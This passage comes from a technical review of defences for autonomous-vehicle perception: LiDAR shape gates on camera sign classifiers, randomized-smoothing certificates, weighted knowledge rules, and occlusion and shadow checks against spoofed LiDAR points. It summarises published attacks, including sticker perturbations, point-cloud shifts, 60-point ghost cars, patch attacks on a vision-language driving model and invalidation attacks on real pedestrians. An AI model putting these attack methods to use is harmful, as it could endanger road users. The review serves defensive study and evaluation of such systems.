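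For driving, comparable work appears to be at an earlier stage. Much of the discussion concerns world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. In principle, a system could flag a sensor reading that contradicts every plausible prediction. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) defines a security failure as a violation of a law, physical or otherwise, that the world model should respect, but says that security evaluation in this area is just beginning. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) recommends testing sensor readings against known physical invariants before they enter the world model, and cites SAVIOR, an earlier defence for autonomous vehicles, as evidence that such invariants are useful. It also recommends checking the model's predictions against physical constraints, because a world model used as a safety checker can be confidently wrong and approve a dangerous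 action.

### Four tests for a candidate

Whatever its source, a candidate invariant should pass four tests: it should hold on benign data, be hard to break without detection, depend on a channel the attacker doesn't control, and rule out enough attacks to be useful.

A relation can fail without an attack because the rule has exceptions or because software measures it badly. The LiDAR shape classifier built by Chandrasekaran and colleagues classified 98% of test signs correctly. At that rate, a car that passed 200 signs a day would misclassify about four of them with no attacker present. A short test can also miss a serious problem. Choi and colleagues found no false alarms in 20 missions for each vehicle, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 14% per mission. Pooling all 220 missions lowers that limit to about 1.4%, provided the vehicles are similar enough. The data should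 also include unusual conditions. In a test with a sharp turn, the drone's prediction error stayed small in winds below 25 metres per second but rose sharply at 30.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether incidents or individual records are counted. Abshari and colleagues report no false alarms when they count whole incidents, but their method flagged 4.1% of the normal one-second records from the treatment system and 5.6% of those from the distribution system. Most of these came just after an attack had ended, while the window still contained falsified data. A plant operator can treat them as part of the same incident, but a car that brakes at every flagged reading would brake for these too.

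An attacker cares about how hard it is to succeed without triggering an alarm. For control invariants, Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know at least one of the vehicle's physical properties, its controller settings or its current commands. In one test, an attacker changed a rover's measured heading in controlled steps, and the monitor detected the attack because the readings didn't match the planned route. But an attacker who keeps the errors below the monitor's threshold won't trigger an alarm. *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020) reports attacks that this type of detector missed and that could take a vehicle far off course or crash it. The perfect detection rate in the 2018 tests therefore applies only to attackers who don't seriously try to stay below the threshold.

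A designer has to trace each input back to a sensor to find out whether an invariant rests on an independent channel. The CIFAR-10 root classifier fails this test because it uses the same pixels as the leaves. So does a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, if it checks the camera's output using the same image. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) explains how printed patches can make such a model misinterpret a scene and lead to unsafe driving.

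World models may not be independent checks either. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) describes attacks on driving world models through their map data and the 3D boxes that mark nearby objects. Up to 55% of the targeted attacks succeeded, and the generated images still looked realistic. The attacker had full access to the model, so this figure doesn't measure success on real roads. But if the perception system itself produces the boxes, a checker that relies on them can inherit the error it is supposed to find.

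For label groups, counting the excluded attacks is simple. With m labels in total and n_g labels in group g, the share of possible mislabellings that the groups exclude is

1 − Σ n_g(n_g − 1) / (m(m − 1)).

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels are each split into groups of four and six, so each split excludes 48 of the 90 possible mislabellings, or 53%. Yet one split improved robustness in the main comparison and the other reduced it. The count doesn't measure how easy each mislabelling was to begin with. For circular road signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found only a small gain in certified radius, because the most likely wrong label was usually another circular sign.

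Clustering tends to make this problem worse because it groups labels that the network easily confuses, so it mostly excludes mislabellings that were already difficult to cause. Putting similar labels in different groups would exclude more of the easy ones, but a root classifier that uses the same pixels would then be less reliable at choosing the right group. A separate sensor avoids this trade-off if it can distinguish the similar-looking signs.

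Equations also need to be tested on actual attacks, because a higher-scoring equation can detect fewer of them. In the treatment system, the highest-scoring equation that Abshari and colleagues list scored 0.966 out of 1 and detected five of the 36 attacks, while a tank-level equation that scored 0.56 detected eight. No listed equation detected more than eight, but all 38 together detected 29. A new invariant is therefore most valuable if it detects attacks that the existing ones miss.

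### Errors caused by too much invariance

Enforcing an invariant makes a classifier ignore certain changes, and some of those changes may matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change the content that determines the class of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing an ordinary network's internal activity. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues (2019) reported that training a classifier to resist small p-norm changes makes it more vulnerable to this error.

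Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why a norm ball is an unreliable guide to which changes preserve an image's label. Suppose a norm ball around an image of a 3 also contains an image that people read as a 5. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the ball must get one of them wrong. A smaller ball can exclude the 5, but it may also exclude larger changes that leave the digit a 3, and the classifier may then be wrong about those. Avoiding both errors requires a measure of distance that matches human judgement, and the paper proves that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

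Researchers edited MNIST digits by hand, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked 40 people to label the results. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit. They then tested a published classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change within that limit. Its labels matched the human labels on only 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes the original label is still correct even when the digit has changed.

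This casts further doubt on the MNIST clustering experiment, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.47. A classifier with 87% accuracy under such an attack probably ignores some changes that turn one digit into another, so the small drop after clustering may not mean the system is worse at recognizing digits.

Physical invariants can cause the same kind of error. If a road crew prints a temporary stop sign on a rectangular board, drivers will understand it, but a system that allows only the usual labels for that shape cannot output "stop sign". Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing invariants might create new vulnerabilities, but they do not settle which ones are harmful.

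Tramèr and colleagues also partly answer this objection. They analyse a task in which one feature determines the true label and the others are only correlated with it in the training data. A designer who knows this can randomise the other features during training, so that the classifier has to rely on the right one. Enforcing this invariance prevents the error because the designer's knowledge is true. When the team tried something similar on MNIST by slightly rotating and shifting the training images, the classifiers agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but still did worse than a classifier with no defence.

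The reply therefore supports invariants that rest on correct knowledge, but such invariants aren't automatically safe. A rule about sign shapes is at least easier to verify than a claim about pixel distances, because a designer can compare it with the traffic code and test it on recordings that include roadworks and school buses.

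## Narrowing the possible labels with LiDAR shape and map location

For road signs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used LiDAR points for the root network and camera images for the leaf networks. The root network identifies the sign's shape, and the leaf network for that shape then classifies the image as one of the labels that signs of that shape can have.

### From 43 labels to one group

The labels come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of 51,840 cropped images of 43 kinds of sign. In the paper's hierarchy, the circular group has 23 labels. Stop is the only octagonal sign in the benchmark, so the octagonal group has one label.

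GTSRB contains no LiDAR scans, so the team trained the root on KITTI, a set of recordings from an instrumented car in Karlsruhe that includes camera images, LiDAR scans and positions. They spent about 40 hours cropping and labelling signs by hand, which gave them 3,138 sign images with matching point clouds.

This gate helps more when the group contains fewer labels. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, the root still detects an octagon, and "stop" is the only label left. No change to the camera image can alter that label. For a circular sign, 22 wrong labels remain possible.

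The root misclassified the shapes of about 2% of the test signs. After such an error, the correct label is no longer among the leaf's options, so a system with this root can be at most 98.01% accurate, however good its camera network is.

### How randomized smoothing certifies a radius

To measure how much the smaller groups help, the team calculated certified radii for the leaves using randomized smoothing, which works for any classifier, including neural networks too large to analyse directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the guarantee behind it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

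Take a base classifier f and an image x, and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often over many such noisy copies. Let pA be the probability of the most common label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then no change to x with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

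can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ from the two-class example. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points around it, and an attacker who changes x by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. Because it is unknown where f switches from one label to another, the proof assumes the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even then, the correct label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), while the runner-up reaches at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). These two limits meet when ‖δ‖ = R. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same pA and pB would give a different answer.

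Software has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set the runner-up's probability, pB, to its largest possible value, 1 − pA, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the lower limit on pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the procedure can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

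More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 got 67% of images right, and 49% right with a radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it got 44% right, and 12% right with a radius of at least 3.

These are small changes in physical terms. An L2 change of 1 can alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255. The hypothetical stickers described earlier, which covered a hundred pixels of a small image, had an L2 size of 5. The certificate within a group therefore covers only faint changes to the pixels, while the hierarchy's shape gate holds against any change to them.

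### Discarding labels without overstating the radius

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the noisy copies of a speed limit sign get the correct label 80% of the time. A triangular warning sign gets 15%, another circular sign gets 3%, and other circles share the last 2%. The radius is

R = 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.036) = 0.47.

Once the LiDAR has found a circle, the system can ignore the warning sign. The runner-up is now the other circular sign, with 3%, and the radius becomes

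R = 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.881) = 0.68.

The smoothing theorem supports this step because the limits in its proof apply to each label separately, and the correct label now only has to stay more probable than the other circles. The sampling procedure would not show the improvement, though, because it sets pB to 1 − pA and so gives 0.42 both before and after the labels are narrowed. Showing the improvement requires a separate estimate of the runner-up's probability.

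The theorem doesn't support a radius computed by dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.85, so that they add up to 1 again. The division treats the share of noisy copies outside the group as fixed, but an attack can change it. After the division, the correct label has 94.1%, the runner-up has 3.5%, and the formula gives R = 0.84. In the worst case consistent with the original probabilities, however, an attack of size 0.80 lowers the correct label to 22% and raises the other circular sign to 39%. The system would then output the wrong circular sign, even though the attack is smaller than 0.84.

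One sound way to redistribute the 15% is to have the network choose the highest-scoring circular sign for each noisy copy. This creates a new base classifier, and the theorem applies to it. The radius rises to 0.88 if the copies previously labeled as warning signs all get the correct label, but falls to 0.44, below the original 0.47, if they all get the label of the other circular sign.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that in their main experiments they discarded the probability estimates for labels outside the group and renormalised the rest. They don't say whether the estimates are shares of noisy copies or the network's scores for each copy. But they state that renormalising can only increase the radius, which is true of shares and not of scores, so they probably renormalised the shares. If they did, the published radii for the leaves are larger than the theorem justifies. Their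 argument for an increase compares only the probabilities before renormalising, so it would justify the 0.68 in the example but not the 0.84.

The alternative is to train a new leaf from scratch on the images in one group. This needs no rescaling, but the new network's boundaries may be in worse places. The team compared both methods on about 200 circular signs. Retraining increased some radii about twentyfold but reduced many others. The largest increase from renormalising was about sevenfold, and most radii barely changed. The team preferred renormalising because it never reduced a radius and needed only one trained network.

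Retraining gave clearer gains on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the team split into living things and objects. The average radius rose by 7% to 22% for objects and by 8% to 15% for living things, depending on σ. At σ = 1, *certified accuracy*, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate, rose from 65% to 75% for objects and from 43% to 54% for living things. The certificates cover only the leaves, not the root, which chose between the two groups from the same pixels.

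### What the road-sign tests found

The two versions of the paper give very different impressions of the benefit. The first reports that knowing the shape increased the certified radius by more than 60% on average. The December 2019 revision used 3,000 GTSRB images for each group and reports mean radii instead:

| Group | σ | Mean radius, all labels | Mean radius, group only | Certified accuracy, all labels | Certified accuracy, group only |
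|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 0.25 | 1.083 | 1.090 | 77.74% | 79.25% |
| Circles | 0.5 | 1.620 | 1.642 | 56.54% | 58.39% |
| Circles | 1.0 | 2.327 | 2.400 | 31.69% | 35.47% |
| Triangles | 0.25 | 1.107 | 1.127 | 71.60% | 76.45% |
| Triangles | 0.5 | 1.641 | 1.659 | 50.67% | 58.94% |
| Triangles | 1.0 | 2.223 | 2.233 | 20.41% | 32.78% |

The mean radius grew by 3% at most. The revision's appendices still report some large percentage gains, which the team attributes to the smaller sample of about 200 signs. A small sample makes an average less reliable, but it doesn't by itself raise the average. How the gains are averaged probably matters more. For example, if the radius rises from 1.20 to 1.21 for nine signs and from 0.05 to 0.35 for a tenth, the average percentage gain is 61%, but the mean radius rises by only 3.6%, from 1.085 to 1.124. The appendices describe this pattern, with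 huge gains for a few signs and tiny ones for the rest, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to the gain for a typical sign.

Even the small gains for circles, where the runner-up was usually another circle, may partly come from the rescaling. Suppose the correct label has 80%, another circle has 15% and signs of other shapes have the remaining 5%. Discarding the other shapes alone leaves the radius at 0.47, but then rescaling raises it to 0.50.

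Certified accuracy improved much more, most of all for triangles at σ = 1, where it rose from a fifth of the images to a third. The rescaling problem also affects this gain less. A label with more than half of its group's total is ahead of every other label in the group, so the unscaled formula also gives it a positive, though smaller, radius.

The accuracy gain may also explain why the mean radius hardly moved. The means seem to include only certified images, and images that are certified only because of the smaller group tend to have small radii, which pull the mean down. If the means counted failures as zero, the fifth of the triangles that were certified would need an average radius of nearly 11σ, far more than sampling can establish. With failures counted as zero, the smaller group raises the average radius for triangles at σ = 1 from 0.45 to 0.73.

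Some of the numbers are still hard to explain. With 100,000 noisy copies, the sample size given in the first version, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 is about 0.95, yet all four means at that noise level are above 1. Rescaling can't fully explain this, because the classifier with all 43 labels also exceeds the limit. According to a footnote, the two designs have comparable certified accuracy overall, which is hard to reconcile with gains in both of the largest groups. The radii are safer to read as a comparison between the two designs than as guarantees.

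The tests also provide little evidence about the complete system. Since GTSRB has no LiDAR scans, the team tested each leaf only on images from its own group, which assumes that the root classifies every shape correctly. The table therefore leaves out the 2% of shapes that the root misclassifies.

### Adding a map

Location can narrow a group further. The team looked up the car's recorded positions from KITTI in OpenStreetMap, a public, volunteer-maintained map. At some places, the type of road ruled out every circular sign except speed limits. A leaf restricted to speed-limit signs had larger certified radii than one that used shape alone, with no loss of accuracy. The first version reports an average gain of over 80% from shape and location together.

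This is a small proof of concept, according to the revision, and the 80% has the same weakness as the earlier 60%. Speed limit signs are also an awkward test case. They share a red ring and differ only in the number, so a 30 is probably easier to confuse with an 80 than with a blue arrow. When the second most likely label is another speed limit, the map removes only less likely labels, so the supported radius stays the same.

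A more varied group of signs might benefit more. For example, if the map shows a motorway, the system could rule out every sign meant for junctions. But these rules depend on the vehicle's position, which an attacker may be able to falsify.

### The weakest classifier sets the limit

An attacker who wants any wrong answer has two ways to get one. They can change the root's answer, which sends the image to the wrong leaf, or leave the root alone and change the answer of the leaf it selected. Success at either is enough, so the guarantee for the whole system is

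R_system = min(R_root, R_leaf).

Suppose a designer replaces the LiDAR root with one that finds the shape in the camera image and has a certified radius of 0.30. The system's guarantee is then only 0.30, even though the leaf's radius is 0.68. A single classifier with all 43 labels would have a larger certified radius, 0.47.

The paper defines its guarantee as the minimum over every classifier in the hierarchy, including leaves that the root didn't select. Taken literally, this definition makes the guarantee zero, because an unselected leaf doesn't contain the correct label and is therefore wrong before any attack. The argument works if the minimum covers only the root and the selected leaf.

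A LiDAR root avoids the problem for attacks on the camera. It doesn't take the camera's pixels as input, so changing them can't affect it, and the limit depends only on the leaf. For attacks on the point cloud, the root is an ordinary network without a certificate, and the formula can't combine a distance in pixels with a distance in metres. The root's robustness to those attacks therefore has to be tested experimentally.

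The team also tried a root that shares its input with the leaves, in the speaker-identification system that first determined gender. At σ = 0.025, the mean radius rose from 0.123 to 0.255 for women and from 0.135 to 0.259 for men, with almost no change in certified accuracy. But a radius of 0.255 is about ten times σ, which is too large to be a valid certificate from 100,000 samples.

### Attacks on the shape reading

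The sticker test used a Velodyne Puck, a common LiDAR, and signs made of different materials. Neither the stickers nor changes in lighting affected the depth measurements. This is the best evidence for the design, because an attack well beyond any certified radius did not change the root's input.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then attacked the point clouds directly. They trained PointNet, a network that takes 3D points as input, to recognise sign shapes with about 98% accuracy, then moved the points in software until the network output a wrong shape they had chosen. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when the target was a triangle, 91% for a circle, 89% for an inverted triangle and 32% for a diamond. By the team's rough upper estimate, it moved surfaces by only 1.2 to 3.2 centimetres. A second attack, which added points resembling a small ball attached to the sign, failed for most target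 shapes.

The team concluded that people would notice such changes on a real sign, which puts the attacks outside their threat model. But a driver passing the sign would probably not notice a centimetre of relief on its surface. The sensor's error is a better reason for reassurance, because the Puck is typically accurate to about 3 centimetres and measurement noise would probably mask much of a pattern this fine. Nobody built the altered signs, so the test shows that the network is fragile but not that the attack can be carried out physically.

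The first version also describes a cruder physical attack, in which metal shapes behind a sign change its outline. LiDAR records how far away each surface is and how strongly it reflects the pulse, and the difference in reflectivity exposed the added metal. This works only if the two surfaces reflect differently. Using reflectivity as well as depth also makes the root less independent of what is on the sign's face, because stickers may alter a sign's reflectivity even though they don't alter its depth.

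None of these tests involved false laser echoes.

### Reporting a conflict instead of overruling it

When the LiDAR finds an octagon and the camera image looks like a speed limit sign, the gate outputs "stop" without reporting the disagreement. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, proposed a design that does report it. An ordinary classifier chooses from all the labels, while a separate feature detector produces a set of permitted labels. The system accepts the classifier's label only if it is in that set. Otherwise, it returns no label and can pass the image to a person. The system can also use several detectors, permitting only the labels that appear in all their sets. The paper proves that this combination stays stable up to the smallest radius of any detector.

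Their experiment used colour, with a detector that assigned each pixel of the sign to red, blue or yellow and took a weighted vote. The team altered 3,021 images of stop signs, by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, to make a classifier label them as one of eight blue signs or a yellow one. The detector still classified the sign as red in 93.5% of the successful attacks that targeted blue signs and 95.3% of those that targeted the yellow one.

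Those attacks did not target the colour detector. When the team searched the same range of changes for any that would alter the colour reading, they found it stable on only about 75% of the stop signs. The colour check was weak on the rest, which were mostly poor images, such as very dark ones, that are also harder for the main classifier.

*Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (Rezaei, 2026) describes a more recent design that compares outlines using only a camera. The system separates each detected sign into black and white regions and measures how much they differ from a template for the predicted label. If they differ too much, it rejects or corrects the prediction. On 300 test images with ten kinds of sign, this raised mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 for finding and labelling objects, from 0.680 to 0.713. The test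 covered ordinary mistakes, so it supports using shape as a second check but doesn't measure resistance to attack.

### Weighted rules in place of a gate

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, let every rule count for something without giving any rule the final say. Their system, KEMLP, combines a main classifier with a set of simpler detectors for the shapes and contents of signs. It uses two types of rule:

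- A permissive rule names evidence that is enough for a label, such as "if the word STOP is visible, this is a stop sign".
- A preventative rule names something the label requires, such as "if this is a stop sign, it is an octagon".

Each rule has a weight, and so does the main classifier's vote. A label's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies, plus the weight of the vote if the main classifier chose that label. The label's probability is proportional to e raised to this score. A rule that two labels both satisfy doesn't change their relative probability.

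Suppose the main classifier's output has weight 2, and three rules have weight 1.5 each: the word STOP implies a stop sign, an octagon implies a stop sign, and a stop sign implies an octagon. Stickers cause the main classifier to label a real stop sign "not stop", but the detectors still find the word and the octagon. The third rule holds under both labels, so it cancels. The other two rules give "stop" a weight of 3, against 2 for "not stop", so the probability of "stop" is e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%.

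Suppose nobody has attacked the sign but the shape detector misses the octagon. A hard gate would exclude "stop". Under the weighted rules, the main classifier and the word contribute 3.5 in favor of "stop", the missing octagon contributes 1.5 against it, and "stop" still has a probability of 88%.

KEMLP learns the weights from examples, and more reliable detectors get larger ones. Gürel and colleagues also prove that many mediocre detectors can make up for a bad main classifier. In the simplest case, the main classifier is always right on normal images and always wrong on attacked ones. There are n rules of each type, and every detector finds its feature with probability α when it should and ε when it shouldn't. Accuracy over normal and attacked images is then at least

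1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With five rules of each type, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, that is 97%.

The result requires the detectors to make errors independently, because ten detectors that fail together are little better than one. This is a strong assumption when they all use one camera, since darkness or a badly placed sticker can hide the word and blur the outline at the same time.

The team tested KEMLP on twelve kinds of sign, including American stop signs with stickers designed by the 2017 method. Against these physical attacks, the main classifier alone was right 5% of the time, and KEMLP raised this to 87.5% without losing accuracy on clean signs. All the accuracies in this test are multiples of 2.5%, so it probably used only about 40 images of each kind. The gain was smaller when the main classifier had been trained on images with small patches covered. That classifier alone was right on 90%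 of the attacked signs, and KEMLP raised this to 100%.

The attacker in this test knew everything about the main classifier but did not target the detectors. In other tests, the team attacked the whole pipeline, but only through a copy trained to imitate it. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors, including their weights, would be a harder test, and the colour experiment suggests that the detectors would be somewhat less reliable against one.

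A designer could make the LiDAR shape reading one more weighted rule in such a system. This would reduce the harm from the 2% of cases in which the root misreads a shape, but it would also give up the gate's main strength. On ordinary roads, a good camera network might be right 99% of the time and the shape reading 98%. Weights learned from that data would favor the camera in most disagreements, including those caused by stickers. KEMLP avoids this by including attacked images in the training data, with a setting for how common attacks are expected to be. The right value depends on the attacker, who can choose to attack when the learned weights favor the camera. The gate needs no such estimate, because the camera's label can never override the shape reading.

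## Checking LiDAR objects by occlusion, free space and shadows

The road-sign designs use LiDAR to check a camera's label. LiDAR data can also expose its own errors, because a laser pulse stops at the first solid surface it meets. A point at 20 metres therefore means that something solid is 20 metres away and nothing solid lies in between. The ray's path is *free space* up to the point and *occluded* beyond it, where the ray gives no information.

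A real object blocks LiDAR rays, so it should have few points behind it and a shadow on the ground. A ghost object made of a few false points blocks very little, so the other rays pass through it and hit the real surfaces behind it.

### A car made of sixty points

In 2019, an attack used 60 false LiDAR points to make Apollo, Baidu's automated-driving platform, detect a nonexistent car just ahead. A real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) investigated why so few points were enough.

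Real cars sometimes return only a few dozen LiDAR points because another object partly hides them or because they are far away. Detectors learn to recognise both cases. Neither reason explains so few points from a car 6 metres ahead with nothing in front of it. To test whether detectors take this into account, the team took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 cars more than 30 metres away from KITTI, and moved them in software to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. Three detectors of different designs (Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN) detected every moved car, and their confidence almost always stayed within 10% of its original value.

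Sun and colleagues attribute this to how the networks work. A network infers a whole car from the visible part using points that are close together, while the object that hides the car may be several metres away. Designers also want a detector to recognise a car wherever it is, so the network gives little weight to distance.

An attacker who copies the points of a hidden or distant car can therefore create a nearby ghost without knowing anything about the detector. With more than 60 points, this succeeded over 80% of the time against all three detectors. One pattern of 38 points, less than 5 degrees wide, also fooled all three. Most of these tests added the points in software. Only two patterns, with 140 and 47 points, came from real laser equipment. They succeeded between 75% and 98% of the time when added to KITTI scans, depending on the detector.

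Training on examples of ghosts helped only a little. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, and both detectors became more than 10% worse at finding the most heavily hidden real cars. Apparently they had become less likely to detect any car with few points, without learning when a real car would have few points.

### Counting the rays that pass through

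CARLO, the team's first defence, applies the missing rule explicitly. It takes each box that the detector outputs and calculates up to two ratios.

The more reliable ratio measures free space inside the box. CARLO divides the box into cells 25 centimetres on each side and counts a cell as free if a ray crosses it on the way to a more distant point:

f = free cells in the box / all cells in the box.

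A real car has a low f because its front hides most of the box from the sensor, while a ghost has a high f because rays cross most of its box. The team compared real cars from KITTI with 600 generated ghosts, and the two ranges of f did not overlap, even after allowing for badly placed boxes. But tracing the rays took about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, roughly as long as the detector itself takes.

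The faster ratio counts points behind the box. The box and the sensor define a wedge of space, called a frustum, that starts at the sensor and continues past the box:

g = points behind the box / all points in the frustum.

Suppose 2,000 rays point at the box, and every ray that the ghost doesn't intercept hits something behind the box. A ghost of 60 points then has g = 1,940/2,000, or 97%. With 200 points, g is still 90%, while for a solid car it is close to zero. In real scans, points from the road surface make the difference less clear, and the ranges of g for real and fake cars overlap once the boxes are slightly misplaced. Calculating g takes about 5 milliseconds.

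CARLO therefore works in two stages. It first calculates g for every box, accepting those with a clearly low value and rejecting those with a clearly high one. Only the uncertain boxes go on to the slower free-space test. CARLO took about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average, which suggests that only 3–4% of boxes needed the second stage.

With 200 false points, the most the team allowed, CARLO cut the attack success rate from over 95% to below 9.5%, and the average over attacks of all sizes was about 5.5%. The remaining successes came from boxes that fitted the ghost so badly that the ratios looked normal. At least 99.5% of the objects that CARLO rejected were ghosts, and the real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. But every test scene contained a ghost, so ghosts would make up a much smaller share of the rejected objects on ordinary roads, where they are rare. CARLO also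 removed some of the detectors' everyday mistakes, such as a flower bed detected as a car.

### Building occlusion into the detector

The team's other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector. It uses the front view, an image of the scene from the LiDAR's position in which each pixel stores a distance. A hidden car and the car that hides it may be far apart in three dimensions, but they are next to each other in this image. The points of a sparse ghost are instead scattered among background points.

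Adding the front view isn't enough on its own. The team rebuilt two published detectors that combine the front view with other views, and the attack worked on them as well as on the original, because the networks relied mainly on the other views. SVF makes the front view harder to ignore by processing it first. One network uses it to estimate the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, and an ordinary detector then receives the 3D points with these probabilities attached.

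The table compares the two defences. Accuracy is average precision, from 0 to 100, for cars of moderate difficulty with no attack.

| Design | Average attack success | Success with 200 points | PointPillars accuracy | PointRCNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 80% | over 95% | 76.87 | 78.58 |
| CARLO | about 5.5% | below 9.5% | 78.60 | 78.61 |
| SVF | about 2.3% | below 4.5% | 74.12 | 76.56 |

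SVF blocked more attacks than CARLO but made the detectors slightly less accurate. It also requires retraining the detectors. The team could not retrain Apollo, so SVF's attack results cover two detectors, while CARLO's cover three.

Adaptive attacks also failed against both defences. Against CARLO, the attacker tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain fewer free cells. Against SVF, the attacker looked for positions where the first network would give the false points a high probability. Every pattern had an average probability below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real cars.

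These attackers, though, could only turn the whole pattern around the sensor and move it nearer or farther, not rearrange its points. Sun and colleagues attribute CARLO's success to this limit, since moving a pattern as a whole hardly changes the size of its box. The tests provide little evidence about an attacker who can place each point separately.

### Checking the shadow on the ground

CARLO works much less well for people than for cars. A car's box measuring 4 by 1.75 by 1.5 metres contains 672 of CARLO's cells. A standing person's box measuring 0.5 by 0.5 by 1.75 metres contains only 28, so a few points can occupy much of it. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) placed 60 KITTI pedestrians 6 metres ahead of the sensor. The value of f was usually zero, whether each pedestrian had all its points or only 60. The values of g for real and fake pedestrians also overlapped,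 between about 0.5 and 0.8.

Their own system, also called Shadow-Catcher, examines the ground behind the object instead. To see whether shadows are common enough to use, the team manually checked 120 KITTI scenes and found a shadow for 597 of 607 objects. The other ten had no clear shadow, typically because they stood directly in front of something else.

Shadow-Catcher begins by calculating where the shadow should be. Seen from above, lines from the sensor past the outermost corners of the box mark its two sides. Its length follows from similar triangles. Let H be the height of the sensor, h the height of the object and d the distance to the object's far side. The ray that just clears the object drops by H − h over the distance d, and it has to drop by another h to reach the ground. On a flat road, the shadow's length is therefore

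l = d·h/(H − h).

An object 1 metre tall, 6 metres from a sensor mounted at 1.73 metres, would have a shadow 6 × 1/0.73, or 8.2, metres long. A car 1.5 metres tall in the same place would have a shadow 39 metres long.

The formula fails for objects that reach the sensor's height or higher. A ray that clears such an object never reaches the road, so the denominator is zero or negative and the shadow extends to the limit of the sensor's range. Many adults and most vans are taller than 1.73 metres, so the software has to set a maximum shadow length for them.

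The next step is to look for points in this region. Shadow-Catcher counts only points within 20 centimetres of the ground, because a taller object farther back can reflect rays that pass over the first one. It also gives less weight to points near the edges of the shadow, where the box may simply be a little too large. A point's weight is

w = 2^(−(u + v)/α),

where u runs from 0 next to the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, v runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and α controls how quickly the weight falls. The anomaly score is the average weight, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1:

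score = (average w − w_min)/(1 − w_min), with w_min = 2^(−2/α).

If α = 0.5, for example, a single point on the centre line, a tenth of the way along the shadow, scores 0.86. A single point near a far corner, with u and v both 0.9, scores 0.02. Points spread evenly over the region, roughly as they would be on open road, score about 0.25. Shadow-Catcher treats any score above 0.2 as anomalous.

Because the score is an average, one stray point in the wrong place can make a real shadow look anomalous. A second test therefore groups nearby points into clusters and passes the number of clusters and their average size to a classifier. Open road behind a ghost produces many clusters, while a real shadow usually has none. The classifier separated the two with about 96% accuracy.

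The team tested the system on 600 scenes, each with a fake car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 metres ahead. The shadow score was 94% accurate overall. It detected 94% of the fake objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones, which would mean many false alarms for a car that passes hundreds of objects a day. The missed fake objects tended to be where the LiDAR had measured no ground. The false alarms came from larger objects behind the real one.

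The paper also says that Shadow-Catcher is 2.17 times faster than CARLO, but the comparison is unfair. It compares a slow case for Shadow-Catcher, 46.6 milliseconds, with the 100 milliseconds of CARLO's free-space test, which CARLO uses only for uncertain boxes. On average, Shadow-Catcher took 4.4 milliseconds for a real car and about 20 for a fake one, while CARLO took 8.5 per vehicle on a different computer.

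### Making a real object look fake

A shadow check gives attackers a new target. An attacker who adds false points behind a real pedestrian might make the system classify the pedestrian as a ghost, which Hau and colleagues call an invalidation attack. This could be worse than the ghost attacks the system was built to stop, which make a car brake unnecessarily, because the car might hit the pedestrian.

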